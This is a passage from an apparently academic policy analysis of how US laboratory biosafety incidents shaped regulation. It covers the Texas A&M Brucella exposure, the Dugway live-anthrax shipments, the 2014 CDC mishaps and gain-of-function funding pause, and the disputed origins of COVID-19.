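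GAO reported that the number of level 3 laboratories CDC oversaw for select agent work rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Over the same period, CDC's budget for overseeing them fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million, and it gained only three inspectors, for a total of 28. In Kingdon's terms these figures are an indicator, and they arguably make a better case for reform than any single exposure. But the change took place over several years, so there was no single event to shock the public.

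### The case is closed

The regulator can also respond visibly under its existing powers. It can ask for a corrective plan, suspend or revoke a registration, refer the organisation for a fine, or call the FBI. Once the laboratory has retrained its staff and passed inspection, a legislator who wants a new law has to explain what the old one could not do. Before 2001 that was easy for possession of pathogens, since prosecutors could point to people they were unable to charge. It is much harder when the rules already forbid what the laboratory did.

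The powers that the terrorism statutes created may therefore have made later statutes less likely. This is not necessarily bad, since agencies need powers so that Congress does not have to legislate after every spill.

### Near misses as good news

People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from a lucky escape. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) by asking participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed.

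In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on through weather that could wreck it. Some learned that the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed. Those participants were more willing to drive on, although everyone was given the same odds of damage. They seem to have accepted the stated odds and still felt safer.

In later experiments with hurricane scenarios, the same researchers and Matthew Cronin found that people who had escaped harm before were less inclined to protect themselves, but that the effect could reverse when the description included a vivid sign of how close the damage had come. So a near miss can alarm people if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The usual announcement after a laboratory exposure, that nobody is ill and the public was never at risk, encourages people to see it as a sign of safety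 instead. None of the participants were legislators deciding on a bill, so the experiments make this explanation plausible for Congress but don't prove it.

A power failure at CDC in June 2007 looks like a real example. Lightning struck near a new level 4 building in Atlanta, where construction workers had earlier cut a grounding cable without anyone noticing. The building lost its main and backup power for about an hour, and with them the negative air pressure that keeps germs inside. It was not yet in operation, so nothing could escape. Some CDC engineers had questioned the design, which relied on distant shared generators. CDC reviewed the design and concluded that it was more reliable and cheaper than putting generators at each building. It gave studies of the system's theoretical reliability to GAO, but no record of the backup working as designed outside a test. CDC may have been right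 about the generators, but it seems to have given the failure little weight compared with its calculations.

### Texas A&M, 2006 to 2008

On 9 February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, into an airborne mist. She was an experienced microbiologist who usually worked on tuberculosis, but she had no authorisation to work with *Brucella* and no training in its risks. She became infected while cleaning the aerosol chamber.

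CDC inspectors made a routine visit to the campus 13 days later and did not notice the exposure, which nobody yet knew about. Her symptoms began more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. She was seriously ill by the time the state laboratory confirmed *Brucella* in April, and CDC thought the outcome could have been worse if she had not remembered the experiment and told her doctor.

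She told the university, which was legally required to tell CDC but did not. A year later, the Sunshine Project came across the case in documents it had requested for another purpose, and the university then reported it. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that inspectors arrived on 16 April 2007 and that CDC stopped the *Brucella* work on 20 April. On 30 June, CDC suspended all select agent research at the university.

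The inspectors also found that several workers had raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever. The university had not reported these either. It came to doubt that the exposures had happened on its campus, and eventually argued that an exposure counted only once someone had symptoms. CDC said that waiting for symptoms would break the rules. About half of people with Q fever never have symptoms, so the university's definition would have left many infections out of the statistics. GAO thought that any rise in antibodies to an agent in use at the laboratory should count as evidence of exposure until someone showed otherwise.

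In February 2008 Texas A&M paid a $1 million fine, the largest in the programme's history at the time. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that the university's new president offered the sum so that research could restart sooner. The law allowed fines of up to $500,000 per violation, and a government spokesman counted more than a dozen violations, so the maximum was above $6 million. The suspended laboratory accounted for about 1 per cent of the university's $570 million annual research spending, or roughly $5.7 million. Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, thought the publicity had hurt the university more than the fine.

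The wider policy result was guidance that CDC and the Department of Agriculture published in January 2008. It explained which thefts, losses and releases laboratories must report, and included a scenario about raised antibodies. The guidance is step three on the seven-step scale, though it interpreted regulations that were already binding. A House committee had held a hearing on biodefence laboratories in October 2007, and the case also contributed to an attempt at legislation.

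### The bill of 2009

The programme's funding authorisation expired in September 2007. The following year Senators Richard Burr and Edward Kennedy introduced a bill to renew it. According to The Scientist's *Senate tweaks bioterror regs*, the bill also included safety training and a system for reporting breaches. It did not pass, and they tried again on 26 February 2009. Jane Harman and Mike Rogers introduced the same proposal in the House. Harman's statement in the Congressional Record cited a new "wake-up call" from that month, when researchers at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where Bruce Ivins had worked, found germ samples that were not listed in their database.

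The U.S. Senate's *Select Agent Program and Biosafety Improvement Act of 2009* was modest. Its main provisions would have:

- renewed the programme's authorisation through 2014
- paid the National Academy of Sciences to study whether the programme had improved safety and what it had cost science
- set minimum training standards, compulsory for anyone registering to work with select agents
- ordered an evaluation of how many high-containment laboratories the country needed
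- created a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting incidents

An organisation that did not regulate laboratories would have run the reporting system. The organisation could have analysed trends and sent out alerts, but not punished anyone or published information that identified a laboratory. Aviation has a similar system, which lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence. Another section would have stopped federal officials from using the secrecy rules to withhold information about a state's laboratories from its health director, provided the state could protect the information.

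LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists the Senate bill as dead and shows no action after it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. ProPublica dates the last major action on the House version to 23 April 2009.

Scientists had organised against Kennedy's bill of 1977, but this one gave them much less to oppose. It had supporters from both parties and a finished text, so the policy stream was reasonably well developed, but it lacked urgency. The authorisation had lapsed more than a year earlier and the agencies had gone on spending money and inspecting laboratories, so nobody lost anything by waiting. Unlike the Bioterrorism Act, the bill had no expiring drug-review fees attached to create a deadline. The committee was also busy with health insurance reform in 2009, and Kennedy, its chairman, died that August.

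Part of the reform agenda went ahead without a statute. A separate Senate bill, the *Weapons of Mass Destruction Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2009*, would have required the government to designate the most dangerous agents as "Tier I". President Obama's 2010 order and the 2012 regulation created much the same category under existing law. The anonymous reporting system was not adopted this way. The Ivins case had created far more pressure for the security measure than the Texas A&M case had for the safety measure, so the different outcomes don't show that security measures are generally easier to adopt.

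### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that killed spores with radiation and sent them to laboratories for research and testing detectors. The Army had mistakenly been shipping live spores for more than a decade. The Center for Public Integrity reports that live spores went to all 50 states, three territories, Washington, D.C., and nine other countries. Some people who had handled the samples took antibiotics as a precaution, and none developed anthrax.

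Dugway's shipments of live anthrax were national news, and nobody could blame them on one careless technician. A Pentagon review found that Dugway's radiation treatment often left live spores and that its tests often missed them. Scientists had no agreed standard for how much radiation was enough. But the shipments were widely scattered and hurt no one, so there was no damaged community or group of victims to demand a law.

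The government did change binding rules in January 2017, when CDC and the Department of Agriculture issued regulations that require laboratories to validate their methods for inactivating select agents and to keep records of the validation. The anthrax mishap at CDC in 2014 had exposed the same weakness. The 2002 Act allowed the agencies to take this step, which is step six on the scale. A long series of exposures can therefore produce law in the broad sense, at least when it reveals a technical fault that a regulation can describe.

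The question of who should regulate the laboratories remained unsettled. CDC and the Department of Agriculture, the two regulators, also run laboratories of their own, so they partly regulate themselves. They had agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, but GAO found in 2017 that they often didn't. The agencies argued that having scientists and inspectors in the same agency gave the inspectors expert help. At a House subcommittee hearing that November, Representative Morgan Griffith summed up the history of failures as "Wash. Rinse. Repeat." An aide to Diana DeGette, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that only legislation could create an independent regulator and that DeGette might support it. The same two agencies were still running the programme jointly in 2024.

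### Fort Detrick closes, mostly in private

In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army institute at Fort Detrick to stop its work with select agents. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the institute's wastewater, and the institute had replaced it with a chemical system. Inspectors found problems with the new system and with how well staff followed containment procedures. The institute said no pathogens had escaped.

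Newspapers made the order public in early August. CDC declined to give a full explanation, citing national security. The institute resumed some work that November and returned to full operation in the spring of 2020. Congress passed no law in response, and the agencies made no general change to the rules, which puts the case at step one.

At Fort Detrick, unlike at Texas A&M, the regulator found the fault itself and stopped the work before anyone is known to have been hurt. That is how the 2002 Act should operate. But the public account was incomplete, so outsiders had to take most of this on trust. The missing information did harm after COVID-19 appeared, when Chinese officials repeatedly pointed to the closure to suggest, without evidence, that the virus had come from Fort Detrick.

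### When quiet correction is the right answer

Some exposures don't call for a new law. Most of the 945 people in the 2024 figures were apparently doing ordinary work on samples whose contents they did not know. They needed prompt medical attention and received it. Congress is also badly placed to decide how large a rise in antibodies proves an infection, or how long to irradiate spores. An agency can settle such questions with specialists and revise the answers later.

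If Hammond was right that publicity is the heaviest penalty, more of it would give laboratories another reason to hide incidents. Aviation safety depends partly on people admitting mistakes without being shamed for them. GAO was unsure how well this would transfer to biology, where workers may not know that an incident has happened. Still, the basic argument for confidential reporting seems sound.

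The trouble is that quiet correction and neglect look alike from outside. The programme suspended no registrations in 2024, which could mean that laboratories behaved well or that inspectors were lenient. Better evidence would come from:

- **Repetition.** If correction works, the same failure should become rarer, including at other laboratories. In July 2014 CDC promised to apply the lessons of its anthrax mishap across the country. Ten months later it was an outside customer who discovered that Dugway's spores were alive. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security found that a training centre had been receiving active ricin since 2011 instead of a harmless form, and as many as 10,000 trainees had worked with it.

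- **Who finds the problem.** Reports from the laboratory's own staff suggest that the system is working. Discovery by a watchdog or a customer suggests that it isn't. By this test Fort Detrick looks much better than Texas A&M or Dugway.

- **The delay before reporting.** Texas A&M took about a year after the diagnosis. Publishing the typical delay would reveal little that could help a thief.

- **The mix of reports.** A rise in reports of trivial spills, with serious exposures flat or falling, would suggest that people are becoming more honest. The annual totals give only a rough idea of this, since they do not break down exposures by cause or severity.

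On this evidence, the handling of inactivation failures before 2017 looks more like neglect. There is too little public information to say whether the same is true of the hundreds of small exposures each year. The reporting system in the 2009 bill would have supplied much of that information without naming any laboratory.

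## Why did the laboratory mishaps of 2014 lead to a funding pause?

Within about a month in the summer of 2014, the public learned of three mishaps at federal laboratories. Nobody fell ill. But in October the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, even though none of the mishaps had involved such an experiment.

### Anthrax, smallpox and bird flu

On 5 June a scientist at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples to see whether a new instrument could identify the bacteria faster than existing tests. The bacteria had to be dead before the samples left high containment. CDC (2014) found in its internal review that the scientist had relied on a chemical treatment that colleagues used on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill. The colleagues recommended waiting 48 hours to check for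 growth, but the scientist moved the samples to laboratories with fewer precautions after test plates showed none at 24 hours.

CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilise and discard the plates after the first day, but had trouble opening the steriliser and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a second scientist found anthrax growing on one of them.

On 1 July, six forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus, decades after vaccination had eradicated the disease.

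Thomas Frieden, the director of CDC, announced the influenza mishap on 11 July. By his account, recorded in ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014), a CDC laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Scientists there noticed in May that the virus wasn't behaving like a mild strain and told their colleagues at CDC, but senior managers heard nothing for six weeks. CDC (2014) later attributed the delay partly to staff who did not understand the reporting rules. Everyone had handled the samples under strict containment, so Frieden was confident that the virus had not escaped.

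### How many people did the anthrax reach?

Reports of the anthrax incident give different numbers because CDC kept revising its estimate. CDC first said that at least 75 staff might be at risk and a day later raised the figure to 86, according to Reuters' *CDC says 86 lab workers possibly exposed to live anthrax bacteria* (2014). CIDRAP's *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach* gives a peak of 84 and reports that CDC cut the list to 62 on 30 June, after asking staff where they had been. Of these, 29 might have breathed in spores and 33 had only been in or near the affected rooms. Frieden told a House subcommittee in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that CDC had recommended antibiotics for 81 people and later concluded that only about half could have been exposed.

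The most useful figures are probably the 62 people still on the list at the end of June and the 29 who could plausibly have been exposed. The number exposed to live anthrax may well be zero. Swabs of the rooms found none, and when CDC put 50,000 spores through the same treatment for 24 hours, only four colonies grew.

### Critics with a proposal ready

CDC first moved to address the safety faults in its laboratories. Frieden closed the two laboratories, stopped all biological material from leaving CDC's high-containment laboratories until each laboratory had passed a review, and appointed a director of laboratory safety. The idea of restricting virus experiments had a separate origin.

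Critics of the 2011 ferret experiments had been making their case for more than two years. On 20 May 2014, 16 days before the anthrax mistake, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that such work carried a measurable risk of starting a pandemic and that safer methods were available. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, then helped organise a meeting of about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Reporters telephoned during the meeting to ask about the mishaps. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who attended, told Undark that there was a "huge luck element" in the attention the meeting received.

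The participants became the Cambridge Working Group (2014) and published a two-paragraph statement on 14 July. Its 18 original signatories included Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised the ferret experiments before the Senate, and Edward Hammond, whose Sunshine Project had exposed the Texas A&M case. Four others, including Casadevall, Michael Osterholm and Michael Imperiale, were among the long-serving NSABB members whom the government replaced that year.

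The statement began by citing the mishaps as proof that even the most secure laboratories can fail. A worker infected with a newly made, highly transmissible influenza virus might start an outbreak that nobody could stop, whereas one with anthrax would almost certainly not infect anyone else. New influenza strains that spread among people have historically infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years. The group therefore wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create "potential pandemic pathogens" until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. It suggested starting with a modern version of the Asilomar conference.

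The mishaps supported only the premise that laboratories are fallible, and the critics had already worked out the rest of the argument. In Kingdon's terms this was coupling, with the Cambridge Working Group as the policy entrepreneur. Some of the group's members wanted a government moratorium, but others thought that too hostile to research, so the statement concentrated on the assessment.

### Scientists for Science

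Two weeks later a rival group, Scientists for Science, issued its own statement. The group's founders were Paul Duprex of Boston University, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia and Sean Whelan of Harvard, and the 36 original signatories included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the ferret experiments. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reports that they were confident scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely, and thought the best protection was well-run, well-staffed laboratories rather than limits on the types of experiment. They also rejected the comparison with Asilomar, because research on dangerous pathogens was already heavily regulated, unlike recombinant DNA research in 1975.

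They were sceptical of the assessment that the Cambridge group wanted. The results of basic research are often unexpected and build up over years, so nobody can estimate the benefits accurately in advance. If there had to be more discussion, they wanted a neutral body such as the National Academy of Sciences to organise it.

The two camps' views overlapped. Casadevall had signed the Cambridge statement but told the NSABB that October that he strongly opposed moratoriums. Ian Lipkin, a Columbia virologist who had signed the Scientists for Science statement, said at the same meeting that universities should not be left to judge their own riskiest experiments and that the federal government should provide a second review.

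### Were the mishaps evidence against the experiments?

The board met five days after the government announced the pause. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record an objection from Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist on the board. He pointed out that the mishaps could have happened in any laboratory that handled pathogens, and worried that officials were targeting gain-of-function studies for unrelated problems.

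Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office had just told the board that the idea for the pause arose during the incidents. Officials had approved risky experiments assuming that laboratories were very safe, and the incidents had made them question that. The U.S. Government (2014) gave the same reason in a list of questions and answers that November.

Officials had some grounds for this. CDC was supposed to set the standard for other laboratories, and the influenza mishap showed that a laboratory could send out a dangerous virus believing it was mild. But the argument applies to any pathogen that could spread widely after an escape, altered or not. Kanabrocki was right that the mishaps revealed nothing specific about gain-of-function research. They gave officials a reason to be more careful wherever an accident would do the most damage, and the altered viruses were the most obvious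 place to start.

Lipsitch tried to quantify the danger at the same meeting. He estimated a 0.2 per cent chance each year that someone in a level 3 laboratory would catch a pathogen at work, and a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an influenza-like infection would then spread. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a year's work in one laboratory would start a pandemic. To estimate the death toll, he assumed that 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people would be infected and that 1 to 60 per cent of them would die.

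The minutes give the resulting death toll as 2 million to 140 million, but the inputs they list multiply to roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion, so the minutes probably contain a mistake. Even the lowest inputs imply an average of about 1,700 deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work.

Other speakers disputed the inputs. Influenza laboratories take precautions that an average level 3 laboratory does not, and Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said that blood tests had found no infections among influenza researchers even when the rules were looser. Lipsitch allowed for better precautions but noted that official records miss some infections. Casadevall thought no figure would ever settle the debate. The calculation makes it hard to dismiss the risk, but its range is too wide to show whether a particular experiment is worth doing. The mishaps of 2014 would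 not have raised the estimate, since they infected nobody, but they changed how far officials trusted laboratories.

### A one-year pause that lasted three

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make certain viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Studies of naturally occurring viruses could continue, and the head of an agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Meanwhile, the NSABB and the National Academies would weigh the risks and benefits, and the process was supposed to take less than a year.

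This was close to what the Cambridge group had asked for, including the comparison with safer methods. There is no direct evidence that officials took the plan from the group's statement, but the group had published a version of it three months earlier. The choice of the National Academies as a venue also gave Scientists for Science part of what it wanted.

The pause was partial. Work under existing federal contracts stopped, but researchers with existing grants or private money were only asked to stop voluntarily. NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the NIH director, Francis Collins, later put the total at 21, of which ten received exemptions. He thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended.

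Some of the exempted projects showed how hard it was to write a definition that covered only the dangerous work. MERS was causing outbreaks, and scientists wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments. Adapting it would make it more harmful to a mammal, so the work fell under the pause. In December, NPR (2014) reported that Inglesby agreed the work should go ahead because the changes were likely to make the virus worse only for mice. NIH approved waivers the day after a meeting on the subject. Fouchier's laboratory, by contrast, had received orders in October to stop work.

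The pause also affected research it was not meant to cover. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that NIH had held up his grant for a few months even though he worked with a low-risk strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to put all his laboratory work on seasonal influenza on hold.

### The review that replaced it

*Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024) describes 2014 as the point when the policy debate shifted from whether to publish such experiments to whether to do them at all. Carrie Wolinetz had directed the NIH office that supported the NSABB, so she was defending a process she had helped to run. The board held six public meetings, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific produced a risk-benefit analysis of about 1,100 pages.

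In a May 2016 report, the NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board recommended review before funding, although a few scientists had wanted a total ban and a few had wanted no new oversight. The White House issued guidance based on the report in January 2017, and HHS published its own framework on 19 December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began.

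Under the framework, a funding agency that receives a proposal to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen must send it to a review group at HHS. The group includes specialists in security, public health and ethics as well as science. It checks the proposal against eight criteria, including whether:

- the potential benefits justify the risks
- a safer method could answer the same question equally well
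- the researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident
- the work is ethically justifiable

In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a loophole in the test for safer methods. He argued that a proposal asking whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets will always pass that test, because only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty. He thought such questions were rarely worth asking because every strain in nature is different. Inglesby would have preferred to see the new system working before the pause ended.

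Outsiders could not easily check how the review process worked, because grant applications are confidential until an agency funds them. One team told Undark that it applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened form of the COVID-19 virus. The reviewers rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

On the seven-step scale, the 2014 measure was a funding pause (step four) and the framework was a funding condition (step five). The actual mistake was moving anthrax that might still be alive. It did not lead to a binding national regulation until January 2017, after the larger failure at Dugway.

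### One event or several?

The CDC laboratory responsible for the 2014 anthrax incident had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent vials containing live anthrax to two other laboratories, one of which discovered the problem. The CDC laboratory tightened its own procedures for that type of sample, and no national pause followed. In 2014 the same kind of error, together with two other mishaps, helped bring about a pause in funding for a whole class of research.

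The 2014 mishaps fit O'Donovan's finding about accumulated events better than the model of a single shock. Frieden said the anthrax incident alone was a call to action, but the others reinforced it. He also told the House that CDC had corrected past incidents one at a time without dealing with the wider pattern. Small exposures usually stay separate because nobody connects them, but here the head of the agency connected them on national television and before Congress.

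The mishaps of 2014 accumulated much faster than the floods O'Donovan measured, however. Floods built up over about three years before states changed their policies, while the mishaps became public within weeks, more like the two air crashes that Kingdon's interviewees remembered. Among other changes since 2006, the ferret experiments had produced organised critics. Several mishaps together probably opened the policy window, but they don't explain why the policy adopted was a pause on virus experiments. If the same mishaps had happened in 2010, they would most likely have led to stricter rules on handling anthrax and little else.

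### Why Congress passed no law

Congress reacted quickly. On 23 June, ten days after CDC discovered the anthrax, leading senators from both parties wrote to Frieden for details, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *HELP Committee Senators Harkin, Alexander, Burr, and Casey Press CDC for Details*. The House subcommittee held its hearing on 16 July. Frieden brought a list of measures he had already begun, and Department of Agriculture inspectors had already investigated CDC under the 2002 Act. As with earlier exposures, these responses left little obvious need for a new law on laboratory safety.

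The gain-of-function experiments were a better subject for legislation because no statute covered them, but the government could stop most of them without passing a law. Imperiale estimates that only a handful of American laboratories do the riskiest work, and NIH has historically paid for it. One of the main arguments for a statute in 1977 was that private companies would escape the NIH Guidelines, but few people in 2014 seem to have worried about private laboratories making pandemic viruses.

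The critics wanted an assessment, with scientists involved in proposing the rules. They had not asked for a law and had no bill for a sympathetic legislator to introduce. Once the White House had promised to finish the assessment within a year, Congress had a good reason to wait for the results. The final policy came out three and a half years after the mishaps.

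## Is a pandemic of disputed origin a focusing event?

Two years after NIH lifted its funding pause, a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, China, where the Institute of Virology had used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses. By May 2023 countries had reported more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization puts the true toll at 20 million or more. No other event that has influenced American policy on pathogen research did a thousandth as much harm. Yet by the end of 2024 the main results for research were another funding condition and a short section in a much longer statute.

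### Measuring the attention

DeLeo and colleagues tested how much the pandemic changed the agenda. They counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of *New York Times* stories, for the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They related these counts to the number of human cases worldwide using negative binomial regression, a standard method for count data. Because the outbreaks differed so much in size, the researchers measured each disease's cases in standard deviations, which reflect how much the number usually varies.

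| Disease | One standard deviation | Reported rise in *Congressional Record* entries | Reported rise in *New York Times* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | about 1,729,000 cases | almost 70% | more than 300% |
| SARS | about 685 cases | 16% | 32% |
| H5N1 bird flu | about 8 cases | 32% | not significant |
| Ebola, 2014 epidemic | about 1,526 cases | not significant | 39% |

Swine flu and the smaller Ebola outbreaks had no statistically significant effect on either count.

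The percentages for COVID-19 are probably too low. The researchers took them directly from the regression coefficients, 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper. This type of regression normally puts coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so the multiplier is *e* raised to the coefficient. By that calculation, entries in Congress about doubled and newspaper stories increased about thirtyfold.

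However, COVID-19 cases were at or near zero in about 100 of the 103 quarters, so the estimate mostly compares the first nine months of 2020 with everything before. The researchers urged caution for this reason. The pandemic almost certainly dominated the news, but the exact multiplier doesn't mean much.

More surprisingly, a handful of extra bird flu cases coincided with a clear rise in congressional attention, while swine flu, which made hundreds of thousands of people ill in 2009, had no measurable effect. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of its confirmed victims, so members of Congress may have been reacting to how dangerous it could become. That would help explain why two papers on H5N1 in ferrets caused such alarm in 2011.

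### A poor fit with the definition

DeLeo and colleagues then compared the pandemic with Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but they concluded that it did not meet the classic definition, for three reasons.

- It wasn't sudden from the viewpoint of American policymakers. China reported a cluster of cases on 31 December 2019, the United States confirmed its first case on 20 January, and the virus was not known to be spreading within American communities until late February.

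- The harm was worldwide, although it fell much more heavily on some groups than others.

- Officials knew before the public did. The Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on 4 January, two days before the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak, and wide coverage began only in February and March.

The last point is weaker than the other two, because a gap of two days is small and anyone who read the newspaper on 6 January could have known something was wrong. The better evidence is the claim that President Trump understood the danger fairly early and played it down in public.

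The pandemic opened a policy window. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws funded tests, sick leave, loans to small businesses and similar help, but none tried to prevent another pandemic or dealt with research on pathogens. Congress was also working badly. Its members were mostly at home from March to June and came back for only three series of votes, all on the pandemic. Congress postponed other business, and legislators found it harder to hold the informal meetings where they pick up new ideas.

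The researchers suggest sorting events by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. SARS in 2003 built up fast and faded within months, as a typical focusing event does. Bird flu built up over years, which gave officials time to prepare. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s built up slowly and had short-lived effects, and the US government mostly ignored them. COVID-19 built up fast and had long-lasting effects. An event like that can open several policy windows, but governments tend to use the early ones for relief. The researchers expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded.

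### The market and the laboratory

Unlike the obvious cause of an oil spill, the cause of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and the dispute affects what a policy entrepreneur can plausibly propose.

The fullest public review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by SAGO, a 27-member scientific advisory group. The group had no raw data and relied mainly on published research. Its members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked for their names to be left off the report, as did a fourth member, who resigned two weeks before publication.

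The case for an animal origin centres on the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many early patients with no known connection to the market lived near it. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. Analysis of viral genomes suggests that the virus passed to humans twice, which is easier to explain if infected animals were on sale. The SARS virus of 2003 probably reached people in much the same way, through civets.

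But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Most of the animals were probably gone by the time investigators took samples, because officials closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020. The closest known bat viruses, from China and Laos, are too distantly related to be the direct source. An infected person may also have brought the virus to the market, where it then spread quickly.

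One argument for a laboratory origin is that the pandemic started in Wuhan, a city with a leading centre of coronavirus research. Reports from Republican senators describe safety weaknesses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and upgrades to its equipment in late 2019. The virus's furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its spike protein that helps it infect human cells, also raised suspicion because scientists have inserted such sites into coronaviruses. But related sites also occur naturally in other coronaviruses. There is no public evidence that any laboratory had SARS-CoV-2, or a virus close enough to produce it, before the outbreak.

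SAGO judged that most of the available evidence favours an animal origin. It also said it could not assess the possibility of a laboratory accident, because China had refused to hand over staff health records, safety audits and details of the research. Twenty-three of SAGO's original members repeated both points in *COVID's origins* (2026), a comment in *Nature*. WHO (2025) said in a statement on SAGO's report that all hypotheses "must remain on the table".

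China's refusal makes the lack of evidence from the laboratories less reassuring. But the refusal is weak evidence of a leak, because China also withheld hundreds of early viral sequences and details of the market's animals, which might have strengthened the case for an animal origin.

### The intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured natural exposure with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three did not favour either explanation. By 2023 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (moderate confidence) and the Department of Energy (low confidence) favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons. The CIA, which had been undecided, joined them in January 2025 with low confidence,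 but it has not published its analysis. All the agencies reject the idea that the virus was developed as a biological weapon, and nearly all thought in 2023 that it had not been engineered.

Political leaders have since made much more confident claims than those in these assessments. In April 2025 the Trump administration published *Lab Leak* (The White House, 2025), a web page that presents a laboratory origin as fact. Two of its arguments are that the virus has a feature not found in nature and that all human cases go back to a single introduction. SAGO's reading of the genetic evidence contradicts both.

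In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of records. Her office wrote of the virus's "lab-leak origins" and accused Anthony Fauci of manipulating intelligence agencies' assessments (ODNI, *Reports & Publications 2026*, 2026). Lawfare, a website on national security law, replied that the documents show only that Fauci attended an expert meeting, received a briefing and suggested scientists the agencies might consult.

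The release included a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the assessment concluded that the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus existed at the Wuhan institute. This finding shows that an accident was possible, but not that one happened. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that Livermore gave equal weight to both origins and that the agencies remain divided.

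More records may still come out. In November, Kamb (2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*) reported that a retired CIA officer disputes the intelligence office's claim that it cannot release more. But after almost seven years, it would be unwise to design policy on the assumption that someone will soon settle the question of the pandemic's origin.

### One pandemic, several possible problems

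If the virus came from the market, the problem is the trade in wild animals, and the remedies are rules for farms and markets and better surveillance of animal diseases. If it came from a laboratory, the problem is research, but the remedy depends on what the researchers were doing. SAGO's category of laboratory-related accidents includes a worker catching a natural virus while collecting samples from bats. Limits on gain-of-function experiments would not have prevented such an infection and would have been relevant only if someone had altered the virus. SAGO found no evidence that favoured alteration over natural evolution.

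The source of the 2001 anthrax letters was also unknown at first, but that uncertainty held up legislation much less, because tighter control over who held anthrax looked like a sensible response whoever had sent the letters. With COVID-19, people who disagree about the cause also disagree about which activity the government should control, and those who worry about laboratories cannot show that their proposal would have saved anyone. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream had plenty in it, but each side could try to join a different problem to its own solution.

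### How the question became partisan

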